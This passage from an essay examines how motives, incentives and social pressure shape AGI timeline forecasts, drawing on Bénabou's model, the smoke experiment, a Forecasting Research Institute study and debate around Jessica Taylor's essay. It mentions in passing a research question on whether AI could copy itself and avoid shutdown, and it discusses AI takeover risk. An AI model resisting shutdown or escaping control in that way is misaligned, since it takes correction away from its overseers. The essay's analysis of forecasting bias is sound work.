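Here q is the probability of good news, and H and L are the project's value after good and bad news. A share α of a member's outcome depends on her own effort, and the remaining 1 − α depends on her colleagues. If q is 0.8, H is 1 and L is −1, the left side is 0.4. The condition then holds if 80% of her outcome depends on her colleagues, which makes the right side 0.8, but fails if only 20% does, which makes it 0.2. When the condition holds, two groups with identical members and identical news could end up with opposite beliefs if their emotional intensity is within a certain range.

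Bénabou's model, though not written about AI, could apply to both early and late dates. At a company that has bet everything on AGI arriving soon, the bad news would be that AGI is decades away. If everyone else keeps spending as though it were close, the eventual collapse will be worse, which gives an employee with shares she can't sell more reason to believe in the early date. In a government department, the bad news might be that AGI is close. If nobody else prepares for it, its arrival will be worse, which makes believing in a late date more comforting.

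Leaders have the most influence in Bénabou's model. Their mistakes harm staff more than staff mistakes harm them, so staff tend to follow them into realism or denial. An AI company's employees could adopt its founder's timeline even if they have all seen the same data and nobody has told them what to think. Bénabou also notes that the model can produce shared fatalism, which might describe circles where people agree that AI will bring disaster and that they can do nothing about it.

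When he wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole company or market, so he relied partly on case studies such as NASA and Enron. Some of his better evidence comes from the American housing bubble. Managers who packaged mortgages into securities were more likely to buy a home at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered unrelated companies. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. Since they were risking their own money, they probably believed what they were telling customers. That fits shared denial, but years of watching prices rise could also have misled them.

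### The fear of looking alarmed

Social pressure can also keep people from voicing an early date or taking one seriously. In a 1968 experiment, Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Grace (2021) quotes Yudkowsky's summary of the results. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five never reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. If students in these groups had responded as often as those who were alone, at least one member of a group would have responded 98% of the time.

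The students who did nothing said they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. This resembles the sincere but biased reasoning that Kunda described.

Yudkowsky argues that people respond to AI in much the same way. They don't want to look panicky, so they stay calm in public and take each other's calm as a sign that there is nothing to worry about. If people do the same with timelines, their forecasts could be too late. Ten professors who each privately think there is a 30% chance of AGI within ten years might each say 10% to sound respectable. Each then hears nine colleagues say 10% and concludes that her own 30% was too high.

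Grace takes the idea seriously but doubts that shame about fear explains much of the experiment. The students in groups were right that there was no fire, and it can be reasonable to worry less when two other people seem unconcerned. In an earlier experiment by the same psychologists, people were slower to help someone having a seizure in another room if they thought others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see their reaction. Fear of looking silly doesn't easily explain that. Many things unrelated to fear are also hard to do in front of other people. Grace thinks she would find it awkward to leave a room full of people filling in questionnaires even if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window.

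In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace concludes that people dislike standing out in general, and that the pressure against showing fear is only somewhat stronger than the pressure to show it. She also disagrees with Yudkowsky about how groups escape this pressure. He thinks people need something like a fire alarm, an event that makes it acceptable for everyone to react at once, and that AI won't provide one. Grace replies that people usually raise a concern gradually, perhaps first as a joke, and that each person who speaks makes it easier for the next. One reader of the essay answered that the lack of an alarm is the problem, because without one people never learn that everyone else is worried too.

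If Grace is right, the pressure can push timelines earlier or later, depending on the circle. In 2021, before ChatGPT, a computer scientist who told her department that AGI was five years away risked looking like a crank. A researcher at an AI company might find it just as awkward to predict AGI in 2060. Grace suggests asking yourself whether you would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI among the people you spend time with, and adjusting if so. People whose circle expects AGI soon could ask themselves whether they would be embarrassed to express doubt.

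The surveys of AI researchers give a rough idea of how much public embarrassment matters. Participants answered privately, so they had little to fear from giving an early date, yet many gave late ones. Embarrassment could explain those answers only if it had already changed what they believed, as it may have done to the students in the smoke experiment. Some researchers may have thought the evidence favoured a late date.

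### Agreement that comes from shared evidence

People in the same circle may agree about timelines because they have seen the same evidence. Engineers who test the same unreleased model every day, for example, will probably develop similar timelines. Circles also attract people who already agree. Both can happen without anyone copying a colleague or believing what suits them.

Shared evidence, rather than bias, may explain why people in the same circle agree, but their forecasts still aren't independent. If twenty engineers expect AGI by 2030 because they all watched the same demonstration, an outsider has learned about only one demonstration. She can be fairly sure that it impressed people, but not that it was representative.

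If two circles disagree because they have different evidence, they should move closer once they share it. The Forecasting Research Institute came close to testing this in April and May 2023, in a study reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and discussed them online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. The study was mainly about risk, so it bears only indirectly on timelines.

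| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, after the discussions | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Eight weeks of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts, and some of the narrowing had other causes. Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

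The sceptics and the worried group nearly agreed on whether very capable AI would exist by 2100, but their dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force in the world were 405 years apart. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and some expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people. The worried group started from the observation that less intelligent species have often suffered disastrously when a more intelligent one arrived. Two people can therefore give dates decades or centuries apart for "when AI changes everything" while agreeing on much of what AI will be able to do.

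The results count against the idea that the groups disagreed because each was in an epistemic bubble. Both could summarise the other's arguments well, and hearing them made little difference. The groups also did not disagree mostly about the near future. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring the groups closer together. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair.

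Ordinary shared evidence therefore doesn't seem to explain why the members of each group agreed with one another. They may have shared something harder to pass on in eight weeks, such as experience of which kinds of argument tend to fail. They may also have shared a motive, which Rosenberg and colleagues mention as a possibility but did not test. The study was small, and the researchers chose participants for their strong disagreement. People with less settled views might have moved further.

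Whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk was one of the most informative things either group could learn about the future. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect this is mainly because people trust their peers' reasoning and would assume that those who changed their minds had learned something important. A wish to fit in would produce the same answers, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations. Either way, people who wait for their peers to change their minds first may keep an old view for some time after the evidence has changed.

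## Critics' accounts of money, secrecy and belief

Critics who distrust early timelines mostly argue from cases. They describe a project that promised too much or a company that raised money on a prediction, and conclude that the people involved expected AI soon for reasons largely unrelated to evidence. These accounts can describe a motive in more detail than a survey can, but the critic chooses the cases, and a critic on the other side could choose different ones.

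Jessica Taylor, who had worked on AI safety research, gave one of the fullest accounts in a 2019 essay that called early timelines a scam. Discussion of the essay went on for years and includes most of the arguments that critics and their opponents use now.

### How an early date can pay

Taylor begins with an unnamed AI organisation that expected AGI within about 20 years. It kept many of its reasons secret, saying they would help others build AGI even sooner. When she described this to a colleague, he called it a really good lie because nobody could disprove it.

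Taylor thinks several pressures produce claims that AI is possible soon. A project to build AI is worth more if such claims are true, so a founder who wants a lot of money has to make them. Fear of rivals has a similar effect, because if a competitor or a foreign government is about to build AGI carelessly, a group that promises to build it safely can ask for money and for permission to discuss its plans in private. Taylor has heard this argument in conversations about AI risk and thinks it generally rests on scary stories.

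She also argues that the field punishes people who doubt it. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the AI programs of the time left out basic features of human thought. Leading researchers ridiculed him, and he recalled that colleagues in AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, ate with him to show that he disapproved of how Dreyfus was being treated.

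Taylor's modern example is Gary Marcus, who had been writing since 2012 that deep learning couldn't reason about causes or abstract ideas. In 2018 he quoted the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio as saying something similar. Other researchers told Marcus to offer solutions instead of criticism, or to make his case at scientific conferences instead of in magazines. Taylor objects that if critics must offer solutions, every acceptable criticism comes with a new story about how AGI might arrive soon.

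The Marcus case fits Taylor's argument badly. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor whose reply she had quoted, responded that she had left out some context. He was more sceptical about near-term AGI than Marcus, who he thought could be quite rosy about it. Yann LeCun, another pioneer who had criticised Marcus, was telling the public that truly intelligent machines were very far away. Taylor added a note that these people might not expect AGI soon themselves, but that their rules of debate still protected forecasts of early dates. That is possible, but a few irritated replies on social media can't show that anyone changed their forecast.

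Taylor accepted that deep learning was a major advance and might change the world within 20 years. She didn't rule out AGI in that time, or the possibility that some researchers had private evidence for it, though she thought this unlikely. She thought most of the distortion came from self-deception, not conscious lying.

But she added that she would have written something quite different, or nothing, if she had found merit in the technical arguments for early AGI. Her conclusion therefore depended on a technical judgement, for which she mostly referred readers to Marcus. In the discussion, she defended a draft calculation that gave a 99% chance that training human-level AI would take more than 10,000 times as many simulated lifetimes as the number of games DeepMind's AlphaZero program had needed to master Go. One reader of the calculation would have said about 50%. Neither had much evidence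 for the figure, and on Kunda's account this lack of evidence allows a wish for an early or late date to influence the estimate.

### Two expensive precedents

Taylor's first precedent is the Human Brain Project. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain by 2019. He later won a European grant, which Taylor puts at 1.3 billion euros, but the project had not simulated a human brain by 2019. Some of her details are wrong. She writes that most people considered the project a failure by 2013, but it only started that year, and neuroscientists' best-known protest against it came in 2014. The project also spent only about half the sum she gives.

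A man with a bold date got a lot of money, but it is harder to say whether the date won him the grant, because he also promised medical research and better computers. To learn whether bold dates are a bad sign, a researcher would need to study all large projects, including the ones that worked, since successful projects can begin with bold promises too. The scientists of the Human Genome Project also asked for billions and set a date of 2005, and they finished in 2003.

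The second, more revealing precedent is the Fifth Generation project, which the Japanese government started in 1982 and which spent about $400 million on computers meant to reason by logic. The *New York Times* reported in 1992 that the project was ending without having met many of its goals, though it had built prototypes with up to 1,000 processors working in parallel. By then, fear of the project had led to new spending in the United States, where companies set up a research consortium in Texas and the Defense Department began a long programme that included self-steering tanks.

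According to the newspaper, some American computer scientists admitted in private that colleagues had perhaps overstated the Japanese threat to get more government support. This is better evidence than the Human Brain Project offers because people inside the field named the motive, though they spoke anonymously and said "perhaps". They were also describing a strategy, and nobody recorded whether the scientists who exaggerated had come to believe what they said.

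Taylor makes the same leap with the Cold War "missile gap", which she calls a lie the US Air Force told to get more weapons. A reader pointed out that the source she cited described faulty intelligence that politicians then exploited. An exaggerated threat can raise money whether the exaggeration comes from lying, wishful thinking or a mistake.

### Who else gains

Scott Alexander, the blogger who later helped write *AI 2027*, agreed that companies were probably too optimistic about dates. But he said that most of the people he knew who argued for early dates worked for nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticized were professors. He added that a group's bias matters only to someone relying on that group. He could also find people, such as religious believers, who were biased towards thinking that AI will never happen, but their bias wouldn't show that it will.

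He also thought Taylor had looked at only one side. He compared her essay to one that called the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and advertising lead people to support it, without mentioning that the same is true of the Republican Party. Taylor replied that there were pressures towards mainstream opinions, including fairly late dates, and that someone could study them too, but she denied that she could have written an equally convincing essay about them. Even if she was right about that, she didn't estimate the pressures on both sides, so her list of pressures towards early dates can't show which way forecasts lean overall.

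Sarah Constantin, another participant, thought Alexander had been too lenient with the nonprofits. Universities and think tanks sell advice, and people want more advice about a technology that brings great opportunities and great dangers. In her view, this gives them even more reason than businesses have to call a technology extremely dangerous. She added that the dangers might be real. Her point is about danger more than dates, although an institute that studies a danger will probably find donors more easily if the danger is close.

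Alexander also objected to the word "scam" because he thought it blurred the difference between lying and sincere but biased reasoning. Taylor answered that she didn't know whether Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known pyramid scheme, was fully conscious of deceiving people, and that such a scheme works the same way in either case. She is right that a sincere founder can mislead investors as badly as a dishonest one. But investigators could prove that Madoff's fund was a fraud because the money wasn't there, and there is not yet a comparable way to check a forecast of AGI.

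A group might also seem to expect AGI sooner than it does for an innocent reason. If it gives AGI by 2030 only a 20% chance, it may still spend most of its time on that case, because an early arrival would leave less time to prepare and extra work would make more difference. A visitor who saw only the plans for 2030 could mistake them for a forecast. To avoid this confusion, one participant suggested settling the probabilities first and then deciding which case deserves the most work.

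Critics repeated many of Taylor's points in September 2026, after two researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI might kill everyone. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that awe at the power of AI attracts funding, and that a slowdown might give some companies more time to make money before they sell shares to the public. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* suggests two motives, marketing and the gratification of believing that the fate of humanity depends on one's work. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* had earlier claimed that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. That may be true even of people who wanted to slow it down.

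Together, these accounts find a commercial motive behind opposite statements. If a company says that its AI is wonderful, it is selling a product. If it says that its AI is dangerous, it is advertising the product's power, and if it asks for a slowdown, it is protecting its profits. Each explanation is plausible, but the statements can't be evidence for the motive if opposite statements would be explained the same way. A critic could fix this by saying in advance what a company without the motive would do. Defector comes close by arguing that alarmed insiders overwhelmingly want the public to accept AI as inevitable, which implies that those insiders wouldn't question whether it is.

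At least one alarmed insider has questioned the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, declared that "superintelligence is arriving" but also urged the industry to rethink that assumption. One executive's post doesn't refute a claim about most insiders, and he risked little by writing it.

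### Reasons that outsiders can't inspect

An obvious defence of the secrecy that made Taylor suspicious is that sharing some knowledge is dangerous. Vaniver, another participant, gave the example of Alice, who won't discuss biological weapons because terrorists might learn from her. If someone writes that such weapons are too difficult to worry about, Alice would rather let the public believe something false than explain how to make one. Readers can't distinguish her silence from that of someone with no counterargument, so anyone who judges by published arguments will tend to conclude that the danger is small.

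The same could happen with AGI. A researcher who expects it soon because she can see how two existing techniques would fit together has a good reason to keep quiet. People who think current methods will fail can explain why in full. Public debate could therefore make late dates look better supported than they are.

How much weight a secret reason deserves depends on how many people would claim one without having it. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who predict early dates, ten have a reason that really would be dangerous to publish. If five of the other 90 also claim to have one, a listener can be 67% confident that any such claim is true (10 out of 15). If 40 of them do, her confidence should fall to 20% (10 out of 50). Since the claim is easy to make and hard to disprove, the second case may be closer to the truth, especially where people admire those who know secrets.

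Some secrets are also less valuable than their owners think. The Contrarian mocks the habit of calling an idea an "infohazard", information that does harm by spreading. Its example is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes everyone who didn't help build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on his website for years, but it became famous anyway.

Outsiders can also imagine a secret where there is none. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay told a story about the Space Shuttle, which the US government said would save money. That claim was plainly implausible, so Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had a hidden military use for the shuttle, and they built a copy to be ready. He meant to show that people can learn something from the mere fact that a rival has a secret plan. The story also supports Taylor, since the Soviet Union spent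 a fortune because it assumed there was a good secret reason behind a bad public argument.

Taylor and others discussed ways for people to keep a dangerous idea private without asking for blind trust:

- **Stating how much is hidden.** A forecaster can publish her probabilities and say what share of her reasoning she is leaving out. If 70% of it rests on arguments she won't share and 30% on the history of similar technologies, readers know how much they would be taking on trust.
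- **Using an arbiter.** Taylor suggested that someone whom both sides trust could hear the secret reasons and report whether they are any good. When another participant doubted that such people exist, she replied that nobody has to be trustworthy to everyone. Each pair of people who disagree only needs one person they both trust.

An arbiter would be most useful for secrets that are easy to judge, such as how well an unreleased model performs. If the secret is an argument about which techniques will work together, the arbiter has to be an expert, and most experts have already taken a side. An arbiter who shares the forecaster's hopes might honestly approve a weak argument. A forecaster could also seal a dated copy of her reasons and open it some years later, once it is no longer dangerous. That wouldn't help anyone who has to decide now, but it would give her a record and make it riskier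 for people to invent secrets.

People sometimes leave out their arguments for reasons other than secrecy. One reader agreed with Taylor about the incentives, then did what she had criticised. He wrote that he put significant probability on early dates but wouldn't explain why, because his reasons were too complicated to convey in a few words.

### Insiders who say they know

In December 2024 Kaj Sotala, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained that many people there expected AGI within about five years but rarely gave good reasons. Some said only that they had thought about it a lot. Others said people at the leading AI companies believed it, or that it felt right given recent progress. He pointed out that most AI researchers seemed to disagree, and asked for the best arguments anyone had. Sotala was part of these circles himself, which makes his complaint harder to dismiss as hostility.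 But he was reporting an impression and hadn't counted how often people gave reasons.

Thorough arguments for early dates did exist by then. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He writes that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is about to happen, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies. A reader who accepts his conclusion can feel that she has joined them, which gives the essay a strong appeal to anyone who wishes for secret knowledge. Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in the subject, since he had founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

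But Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't depend on secrets. He says he used public information, his own ideas, common knowledge in the field and some San Francisco gossip. He estimates that the computing power behind the best models grows about threefold a year and that better algorithms add roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. He adds the gains from turning chatbots into systems that can use a computer and work for longer. He compares GPT-2 in 2019 to a preschool child and GPT-4 in 2023 to a clever secondary-school pupil, and he expects a jump of similar size by 2027.

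Readers can dispute each step of the argument without knowing anyone in San Francisco. They can check the growth rates and ask whether "preschool child" and "secondary-school pupil" are points on one scale. Deleting the passage about the few hundred people would make the case for 2027 neither stronger nor weaker. But the passage is a reason to suspect that some readers believed him because they found it flattering.

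The insider claims of autumn 2026 give outsiders less to check. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, put the chance of this within ten years above 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* says hardly anyone asked what these claims were based on, because journalists assumed that the people who make a technology must understand it best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who thinks reporters are credulous towards insiders of every kind but ignore critics or label them "sceptics".

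The complaint is partly fair. An engineer at an AI company knows what its newest model can do and how fast its models have been improving, which helps in forecasting next year's models. That knowledge is much less useful for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction, which also depends on how governments, companies and the AI systems will behave in an unprecedented situation. But Prospect goes on to say that the real counter-argument is about how the industry frames the debate, not about the probabilities. Even if Prospect is right about the framing, that doesn't help anyone judge whether 10% is too high or too low.

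Another episode involves two insider claims, only one of which outsiders can check. According to Common Dreams, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's chatbot Claude believed they had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Wang's declaration about superintelligence was implicitly a response to this, made before anyone had verified the proof. Other mathematicians could check the proof, and if it holds, Alpöge's employer and shares will make no difference. There is no comparable way to check that superintelligence is arriving.

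### Is belief in AGI like a conspiracy theory?

Critics who compare belief in AGI to a faith or a conspiracy theory make a broader charge than Taylor's. In the *MIT Technology Review* article *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, Heaven (2025) describes how a fringe idea became central to the technology industry through conferences, influential people, and predictions of paradise and disaster. He argues that the idea is impossible to debunk because it has no precise definition and the predicted date of AGI's arrival keeps moving. In his account, believers look for hidden truths and hope for something like religious transcendence.

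People who talk this way are easy to find. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, which calls AGI a "vague signifier", opens with Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank. In January 2025, at the White House announcement of a huge investment in AI, Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon". He promised that an even greater intelligence would then solve problems nobody had thought solvable, and announced the beginning of a golden age. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, whose title borrows "eschatology", the theological word for the study of the end of the world, quotes a prediction that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, after which people could in theory have anything else they want.

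Most of the features these critics list also occur in beliefs that nobody would call conspiracy theories. For each feature, the table separates the ordinary version from the version that would suggest a closed belief, one that no evidence could change.

| Feature | Where else it occurs | What would suggest a closed belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The date moves | Forecasts of where a hurricane will land | It moves only when a deadline passes |
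| The definition is vague | "Recession", "middle class" | Believers redefine the term after seeing the result |
| Some reasons are hidden | Military research, unreleased products | Nobody may ever check them, however trusted |
| The outcome is rescue or ruin | Forecasts of pandemics and nuclear war | The promise or threat is itself the reason to believe |
| Believers dismiss critics | Most scientific quarrels | Any doubt proves that the doubter is dishonest |

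On the first row, the best-documented forecasters don't look closed. In 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later, well before those dates had arrived, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again when progress picked up. An older line of forecasts has hardly moved. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used what scientists knew about the retina to estimate how much computing the whole brain does. He then calculated that this much computing power would become affordable in roughly the 2020s. The novelist Vernor Vinge cited him in 1993 and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Moravec's method assumes that enough computing power is nearly all AI needs, which may be wrong. But both men gave their reasons and a date, and neither has postponed the date to keep it in the future.

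Heaven's argument about definitions is stronger, because "AGI" is so vague that a failed prediction is easy to excuse. But forecasters can avoid this problem by predicting something narrower, as several have.

Public test results are the best evidence against the idea that believers depend on hidden truths. The *AI 2027* forecasters predicted scores on public tests for 2025 and then published their misses, such as the one on fixing software bugs. People with no stake in early dates could also follow METR's measurements, which showed AI reliably completing software tasks of more than an hour by April 2026. Todd found that most forecasters had expected too little progress. Conspiracy theories seldom produce numerical predictions that opponents can score. The results also make it hard to agree with Defector that today's AI is a kind of autocorrect with a large vocabulary.

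None of this shows that AGI is close. A sceptic can accept every score and still argue that the tests leave out what matters, such as learning on the job or coping with a messy house. This is reasonable if he says which result would change his mind. But if he names a new missing ability each time AI passes a test, his belief has become as closed to evidence as the one he criticises.

The religious comparison is even weaker evidence about dates. Critics call both hopes of paradise and fears of apocalypse religious, so the label applies to anyone who expects AI to matter enormously. The comparison does describe a motive that some people have. Son was hoping for a golden age while announcing an investment that would pay off if others shared the hope, so his "very, very soon" is weak evidence about timing. But rejecting a careful forecast because it sounds religious would repeat the genetic fallacy.

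### The charge of denial

People who expect AGI soon say that others favor late dates because these protect them from fear or from looking foolish. One participant in the discussion of Taylor's essay gave some support to the idea that people fear looking foolish, writing that late dates were the dominant view among AI researchers and that early ones had a reputation as hype. Older researchers remembered the "AI winters", when funding collapsed after earlier promises had failed, and worried that it would happen again. Late dates seemed more scientific to them. The participant listed well-known researchers who had publicly said that AGI was far away, including LeCun, Bengio, Rodney Brooks and Geoffrey Hinton.

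Another participant said this position is comfortable because it lets researchers say that AGI is unrealistic or very distant but that ordinary AI will change the world. Their work is then important enough to fund, and they don't have to think about whether it is dangerous. Taylor's financial argument assumed that researchers need to predict early AGI to attract money, but they don't if large promises about ordinary AI are enough.

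Hinton's later career shows how hard it is to tell embarrassment from honest opinion. In 2018 he was among those saying AGI was nowhere close. Prospect reports that he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, and that in September 2026 he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". He may have been reluctant to sound alarmed in 2018, or he may have changed his mind when the models improved, as he has said. He felt freer to speak after leaving, which suggests that people in the industry do hold back, but not that he had held back about dates.

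In laboratory experiments, people showed more wishful thinking about shocks and losses than about gains, which gives some indirect support to the charge that sceptics can't face their fear. We can test the charge against a particular sceptic. If he gives late dates because AGI frightens him, he should be sceptical mainly about frightening things, and no more sceptical than other people about electric cars or space tourism. Brooks, however, was doubtful about all of these, and by his own scoring his predictions about them were, if anything, too optimistic. His late dates for AI look like part of a general belief that technology takes longer than its promoters say.

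Fear should also make people avoid the subject, as some people at risk of Huntington's disease decline to be tested for it. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week study of AI risk, the median sceptic spent more than twice as many hours on the project as the median worried participant. These sceptics volunteered for a research project, so they may be unusual. Denial probably explains people who refuse to think about AI at all better than it explains those who publish detailed arguments for late dates.

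People who accuse a sceptic of denial can interpret any reaction as support for the accusation. If he seems calm, they can say that the denial is working, and if he seems angry, that the accusation upset him because it is true. Critics of the industry do the same when they treat every statement a company makes as marketing.

An early date can also be a comfort. One participant noticed that people around him often said "but timelines are short" when someone proposed a plan that would take decades. He suspected that some of them were using this as an excuse to avoid hard problems, since most weren't making serious ten-year plans either. Someone who expects the world to change completely by 2030 doesn't need to worry about a pension or finish a difficult degree. People are supposed to find the opposite comfort in late dates, and both may be real.

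Six years after Taylor's essay, one of the AI professionals who had commented on it admitted having been far too pessimistic about how useful AI would become. Whatever their incentives, the enthusiasts of 2019 had been right that most people underrated AI, though perhaps wrong to call it AGI. Another reader thought the people Taylor had considered deluded now looked very accurate. Both were judging the general direction, because the predicted dates haven't come yet. In a survey that Taylor had cited as a sign of how far the deception had spread, 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years, which means by 2029.

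## Forecasters' self-reports and costly actions

Critics have to guess what other people want, but some forecasters have described their own wishes in public. A few people in AI have also given up money, time or sales, which would need another explanation if they don't believe what they say.

### What forecasters say about their own motives

The most systematic self-report is Lifland's (2022) *Reasons I've been hesitant about high levels of near-ish AI risk*. Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, listed what made him reluctant to believe that AI was both fairly close and very dangerous, and sorted the reasons by whether they ought to affect his estimates.

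He decided that several of his reasons for doubting AI risk should not influence him. He enjoys arguing, and it bored him to agree with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranked AI risk as the world's most important problem. He wanted children and found it hard to accept that AI might be the likeliest reason for them to die young. He also likes being proved right, but nobody would be left to credit him if he correctly predicted the end of the world, and he would be embarrassed if he were wrong. The reasons he considered possibly good included the deep disagreements between people who study the subject, the number of smart people who aren't convinced, and the resemblance of AI risk claims to religious stories about rescue or ruin.

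All the motives he rejected would have pushed him towards later dates or lower risk, even the contrarian instinct, which critics usually connect with early dates. His circle already ranked AI first, so being contrarian there meant being less alarmed. His median date for AGI moved much earlier over the next three years. This could be because he stopped giving in to these motives or because he watched AI improve.

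Lifland also caught himself in a double standard that gave him a reason to discount anyone who worried about AI. When AI experts worried, he found it suspiciously convenient that they thought their own field was the most important one, and when other people did, he thought they didn't know enough.

In a comment on Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about how fast AI might improve as it nears human level, one reader compared the biases towards early and late dates. He granted that selection pushes people in AI safety towards early dates. But he thought most other people lean late because they avoid weird ideas, fear sounding like crackpots, like to sound like sober sceptics and know little about the history of technology. He suspected that the biases towards late dates were stronger on the whole, though not in everyone, and he preferred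 to judge the arguments directly. He offered no measurements, and not knowing the history of technology isn't a motive. Even if he is right about the public, he could be wrong about the much smaller group of people who publish timelines.

Elmore (2025) leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines*, she says she thinks people keep discussing timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. These motives don't obviously push forecasts earlier or later. Wanting the right answer could improve forecasts, and would distort them only if people admired bold dates more than accurate ones.

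Her main evidence is that people seldom connect their predicted dates to anything they could do. Several readers replied with decisions that do depend on dates, such as whether to go to graduate school, when donors should spend their money, and which American political party to build ties with. One added that published models sometimes give later dates than the ones people repeat at AI companies and Bay Area parties. If so, having to write the numbers down may restrain forecasters.

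Michael Smith, who posts as Valentine, co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation close to the AI safety movement. He writes on his forum profile that he realised in 2020 that he had been using fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug". In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post from about June 2025, he suggests, without being sure, that some people carry pain from infancy that they can't recognise, and express it by describing the world as terrifying. In his account, friends who respond with equal alarm make them feel heard but not comforted, so the alarm grows.

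He expects people in this state to say in 2028 that AGI is a little further off than they thought but still just around the corner. So he asked readers to agree in advance to seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels much like 2025. He compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far.

Agreeing in advance is a good idea because it makes a disappointing result harder to explain away, but 2028 is a poor choice of date. A commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that AI would visibly upend the world before 2028, and a sceptic gave 2%. Reaching 2028 without upheaval would be 80% likely if the forecaster was right and 98% likely if the sceptic was. Someone who began undecided between them should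 then still give the forecaster a 45% chance of being right. If the forecaster had said 80%, that would drop to 17%. Even then, the result would show only that the forecaster was wrong, which could have happened without any buried pain.

Smith also wondered whether *AI 2027* gave a sincere date or one chosen to frighten people. A co-author, evidently Kokotajlo, answered that he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. He added that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthen again, which had not happened between 2020 and 2024. If he prefers later dates, that preference should have slowed his move to much earlier ones in those years.

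A co-founder of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, has argued against fears of AI and stands to profit if others agree. He answered suspicions about his financial motives by pointing to hundreds of comments he had made saying the same things since at least 2023, before he planned to start a company. This is useful evidence, because a financial stake can't produce a belief that came before it. One reader objected that the comments only showed he wasn't lying, since motivated reasoning is largely self-deception and people will sacrifice a good deal to keep their story about themselves consistent.

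Critics said Yudkowsky's income depended on fear of AI. He replied that he had received a gift of cryptocurrency partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. Such a gift removes some of the financial motive, but a man known for one opinion for twenty years would still find that opinion hard to give up.

### Why introspection settles little

If Kunda is right, a person who reasons towards a conclusion she likes notices only her reasons, so she may not be able to tell us whether a wish affected her forecast.

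The students in the smoke experiment claimed they paid little attention to one another. In Mayraz's price-forecasting experiment, even the students who denied skewing their forecasts showed a bias.

Forecasters' admissions of bias can mislead as much as their denials, because people can name a plausible motive and miss the one that mattered. Some motives are also easier to admit than others. For example, admitting to a contrarian streak is fairly flattering, but few people write that they adopted a date because their boss believes it.

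Self-reports can help show that a motive exists, but not how many years it shifts a forecast, because even someone who identifies a real bias can't feel how large it is. Lifland's early attempt to correct for other people's bias probably went too far. Self-reports are most useful for finding motives that outsiders hadn't thought of, such as Kokotajlo's relief at later dates.

### A resignation and a letter

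A listener can learn things from a speaker's conduct that can't be learned from their words. In the earlier example of the adviser and the founder, the important question was how often a speaker says "soon" when it is false. People who have to give something up to say it will lie less often, but they will still make honest mistakes and may have deceived themselves. Some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields in 1844 because they expected Christ to return that October. They were plainly sincere, but they were mistaken.

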